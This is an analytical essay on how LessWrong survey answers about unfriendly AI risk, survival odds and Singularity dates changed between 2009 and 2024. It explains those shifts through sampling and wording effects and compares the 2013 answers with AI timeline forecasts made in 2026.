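Between 2011 and 2016, the share of respondents who thought unfriendly AI was the most likely catastrophe stayed between 13% and 18%, and the median estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophe remained 80%. The median date for the Singularity changed more, from 2067 in 2009 to 2090 in 2014 and then to 2080 in 2016.

| Edition | Respondents | Chose unfriendly AI (as published) | Chose unfriendly AI (of those naming a listed disaster) | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe, mean (median) | Median Singularity year |
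|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | | | | 2067 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 16.5% | 18.3% | 67.6% (80%) | 2080 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 13.5% | 14.7% | 71.1% (80%) | |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 14.2% | 15.4% | 72.9% (80%) | 2089 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 16.2% | 17.6% | 72.1% (80%) | 2090 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 17.2% | 17.6% | 76.3% (80%) | 2080 |

The table stops at 2016, the last edition with more than a thousand respondents. Alexander left the Singularity date out of his 2012 results, although the raw data contain it. The 2009 edition matters here mainly for its Singularity date. Alexander noted in 2011 that most probabilities were within a point or two of the 2009 figures, even though the sample was more than six times as large. He took this as a sign that the survey measured the community's prevailing opinion and not the views of one random group. The similarity makes a fluke in 2009 less likely, but the same kinds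 of reader may have volunteered both times.

### AI's share of the catastrophe question

*2016 lesswrong diaspora survey analysis part four politics 2* lists each disaster's share with its change since 2014, and AI is up by one point. AI's share rose because the denominator changed. The 2014 percentages were shares of everyone who took the survey, including people who skipped the question, while the 2016 percentages were shares of the 1,577 people who answered it. The eight published changes add up to a gain of 5.7 points, when they should roughly cancel out. Among people who named one of the eight listed disasters, AI's share was 17.6% in both years.

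AI's published share fell 2.3 points from 2011 to 2013, but two random samples of those sizes could easily differ by up to 2.8 points even if opinion had not changed. The drop from 2011 to 2012 was slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but five editions make ten possible pairs, and one pair in ten can easily look unusual by luck. In a chi-squared test, which checks all five editions at once, differences this large would occur about one time in twelve if nothing had changed. The result is only a rough guide, because the test assumes separate random samples and many people answered more than one edition, but it gives little reason to think that AI's share rose or fell.

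On the same basis, however, the share for nuclear war rose from 13.9% in 2013 to 17.2% in 2014 and 21.1% in 2016, far more than chance would explain. The 2016 organiser wondered whether new respondents or the geopolitical situation was responsible. Russia annexed Crimea between the 2013 and 2014 editions, which fits the geopolitical explanation, but the 2016 edition also reached many people outside LessWrong.

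The 2014 edition also asked respondents about MIRI. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement with its mission at 3.9 on average (median 4) and its effectiveness at 3.2. Only 16% of the same respondents chose AI as the most likely catastrophe. This supports the readers who had argued in 2011 that a person could take the institute's concerns seriously and still think another disaster was more likely.

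### The average chance of survival rose

The median answer to the survival question stayed at 80%, but the mean rose from 67.6% in 2011 to 76.3% in 2016, so the average estimate of the risk fell from about 32% to 24%. If the 2011 answers were about as spread out as the later ones, chance would account for a difference of only about two points.

The more pessimistic respondents' answers seem to have changed most. The lower quartile rose from 50% in 2011 to 60% in 2013, then fell to 55% in 2014, while the median stayed at the same round number. The answers also became less spread out, with the standard deviation falling from 25.6 points in 2014 to 22.9 in 2016.

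Part of the rise could be because 2100 was five years closer in 2016 than in 2011. If people spread the risk evenly over the remaining years, that alone would lower the risk by just under two points. People who answered the question backwards could also have pulled the early means down, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. If a typical confused respondent meant 80 and typed 20, about one person in seven would have needed to make the mistake in 2011, and nobody in 2016, to produce the rise.

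*2014 Survey Results* repeated the sign error from the 2013 commentary. Alexander called it weird that belief in catastrophic risk went with less agreement with typical LessWrong ideas, including MIRI's mission. But the correlation between the survival answer and agreement with the mission was −.174, which means that people who agreed with MIRI gave humanity slightly worse odds of survival, as one would expect.

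### Why the Singularity date moved

The median Singularity year moved 22 years later from 2009 to 2013. Four of those years reflect the time between the surveys, since a respondent who always expected the Singularity in 60 years would have given a date four years later in 2013. Counting from the year of each survey, the median wait was 58 years in 2009, 69 in 2011, 76 in both 2013 and 2014, and 64 in 2016.

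The 2009 median of 2067 is also the least certain. It comes from at most 166 answers, and in a random sample of that size the true median could lie anywhere from about the 42nd to the 58th percentile of the answers. If the 2009 answers were spread out like the 2011 ones, that range runs from roughly 2057 to 2087, so the 13-year change between 2009 and 2011 could be noise.

The 2009 mean was the year 9899, which Alexander blamed on a single answer of 100,000. One such answer among 166 would add only about 600 years, so there must have been other very late dates or a mistake in the figures. Neither would change the median much.

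The median's move from 2080 in the 2011 edition to 2089 in the 2013 edition is harder to dismiss, because both editions had many more answers and the lower quartile also moved, from 2050 to 2060. The upper quartile stayed at 2150. Even so, it took few people to move the median. About a quarter of the 2011 answers lay between 2080 and 2150, so if that quarter was spread evenly, only about 3% of all the 2011 answers fell between 2080 and 2089. People also favour round years, so a few changed answers can move the median by a decade.

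In 2012 Alexander told respondents to assume that a Singularity would happen. For any one person, this new wording can only make the date earlier or leave it unchanged, yet the median moved nine years later. Opinion may have shifted by more than that, with the wording hiding some of the change. But the new wording could also have changed who answered. Someone who thought a Singularity less likely than not might have left the 2011 question blank because they had no sensible date to give. The 2012 wording allowed that person to answer, and people who doubt that something will happen may also expect it to take a long time.

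Anchoring on the year 2100 is a weaker explanation. The small difference that Alexander found in his 2011 check was the opposite of what anchoring would produce. Even if that check missed a real effect, the effect could explain a change between editions only if it was stronger in 2013 than in 2011.

The median moved ten years earlier between 2014 and 2016, after a previous move of about the same size in the opposite direction, though the 2016 organiser thought it had not changed much. The 2016 figures included the kind of silly answers that Alexander had removed from his, but removing them had moved the 2013 median by only a year.

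Respondents to the 2016 edition also estimated when most people in their country would have trouble finding work because of automation. The median answer was 2050, thirty years before the median date for the Singularity. Respondents then had to pick two worries about the end of work. The most common, chosen by 1,066 people, was that the rich would keep all the resources. Only 416 chose the worry that the machines would not need people and would let them starve or get rid of them.

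### New respondents or changed minds

In 2013, only 638 respondents (39%) said they had taken an earlier edition. The share was about the same in 2012 and rose to half in 2014. With so much turnover, the median answer could change without anyone changing their mind.

A small difference between new and returning respondents would have been enough to produce the whole nine-year move in the median. Suppose that 45% of the people who gave a year in 2013 were returning from 2011 and answered exactly as before, with about 53% of them naming a year before 2089. The median for the whole group would still reach 2089 if 47 or 48% of the newcomers named a year before then.

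First-time respondents were not necessarily new readers, though. Alexander estimated that the roughly 1,200 respondents in 2012 included 500 who had taken the previous survey, 400 who had been around at the time but missed it, and 300 who were new. About three quarters of those who had posted in the main section of the site had taken the 2011 survey, compared with about a quarter of those who only read it. Differences between editions therefore partly reflect which occasional readers happened to see the announcement.

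The 2016 edition changed the surveyed population even more. Many people had left the forum for related blogs and groups, so the organiser called it a "diaspora" survey and sought their answers too. 837 respondents belonged to the community around *Slate Star Codex* and 354 to LessWrong. The earlier Singularity date and the higher odds of survival could both reflect this wider group.

### The smaller editions

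Turnout fell sharply after 2016. About 300 people responded in 2017, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Turnout depended heavily on publicity, so the readership didn't necessarily shrink at the same rate. In 2023 the organiser advertised the survey in one place at a time and watched how many responses came in over the next day or two. The organiser attributed part of the 2024 drop to promoting the survey less during a busy December.

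The respondents also changed. The share who worked in AI or studied it was 2.9% in 2013, 15.6% in 2023 and 15.4% in 2024. The organiser pointed out that the boundary between AI and ordinary programming was blurring, so some of the increase may come from people relabelling similar work, but that probably doesn't explain a fivefold rise. When the 2023 edition asked which neighbouring communities people belonged to, many wrote in "AI safety". The median age rose from 25 in 2013 to 31 in 2024.

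A modern LessWrong survey therefore samples a group with much more direct experience of AI. If its members expect the Singularity earlier than the 2013 respondents did, readers may have revised their forecasts after a decade of progress, or people who expect powerful AI soon may have taken jobs in the field and joined the forum. Tracking the same people over time would distinguish these explanations, but the census was not designed to do that.

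### The 2013 dates beside the forecasts of 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, concluded in its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update's estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

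The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, got much later dates from a panel it polled in April and May. It published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of predicting events.

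The definitions don't explain the gap. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as hard as beating very good professionals at desk jobs, yet the AI Futures Project gives the first milestone a substantial chance of arriving about twenty years before the panel's date for the second. The panel answered half a year earlier, and the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November, so some of the disagreement may come from when the forecasts were made. Much of the rest probably depends on how far AI can speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up this research at one leading lab.

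Both forecasts are earlier than 2060, the lower quartile in 2013, so about three quarters of the LessWrong respondents who named a year chose one later than either. However, neither milestone is the Singularity, which could follow soon after AI replaces the best researchers, or much later if experiments, chips or electricity limit progress. The conditions also differ, because LessWrong respondents assumed that a Singularity would happen at some point, possibly centuries from now, while the panel assumed that its milestone would come by 2100.

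Nobody can yet say whether 2089 was a good forecast. It was the midpoint of what a respondent thought possible, so it doesn't show whether that person considered 2030 nearly impossible or only somewhat early. Even people who expect fast progress can give a very wide range of years. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland gave 2028 and 2165 for the same probabilities.

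Estimates of the danger are also hard to compare. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a gathering gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. The median LessWrong respondent in 2013 gave a risk of 20%, which is close to the 25%, but the two questions covered different outcomes. The 2026 question included a bloodless takeover by AI, while the 2013 question included disasters from which humanity could recover.
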